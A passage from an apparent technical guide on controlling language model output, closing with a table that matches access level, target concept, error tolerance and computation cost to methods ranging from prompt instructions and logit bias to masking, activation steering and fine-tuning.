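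The choice also depends on how long the change has to last and how many users need it. Fine-tuning makes sense for a behaviour that every user needs for months, because the training cost is spread over many requests. A bias is better for a quick experiment or a preference that differs between users.

### Choosing a method

Each row of the table gives a method to try first. The six-step test applies to all of them.

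| Access | Concept | Tolerance for errors | Extra computation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, text only | Tone, style or stance | Some misses are acceptable | Almost none | Instruction in the prompt |
| Hosted model, text only | A word or phrase the model rarely uses | No misses | A new run for each rejected reply | Check finished replies and redraw |
| Hosted model that accepts logit bias | A few words with single tokens | Some misses are acceptable | None | Mild fixed bias, with an instruction |
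| Token probabilities at every step | Phrases and sentence patterns | Very few misses | 3 to 25 times as long with very long lists | Back up and resample |
| Token probabilities at every step | A script, data format or grammar | No invalid output | Little for masking, several times as much for weighted partial texts | Masking, or weighted partial texts if most unsteered output breaks the rule |
| Token probabilities and labelled text | Reading level or formality | Some misses are acceptable | Almost none | Score table applied to the likeliest tokens |
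| Token probabilities and labelled text | Toxicity or sentiment | Some misses are acceptable, after checks on dialects and identity terms | About 2 to 4 times as long | Auxiliary model |
| The model's internal state | A trait with no clear word list | Some loss of fluency is acceptable | Almost none | Activation steering at a tested strength |
| Weights and a training budget | Refusal or another decision without distinctive words | Errors are costly | Training, then almost none | Fine-tuning or a trained control token |
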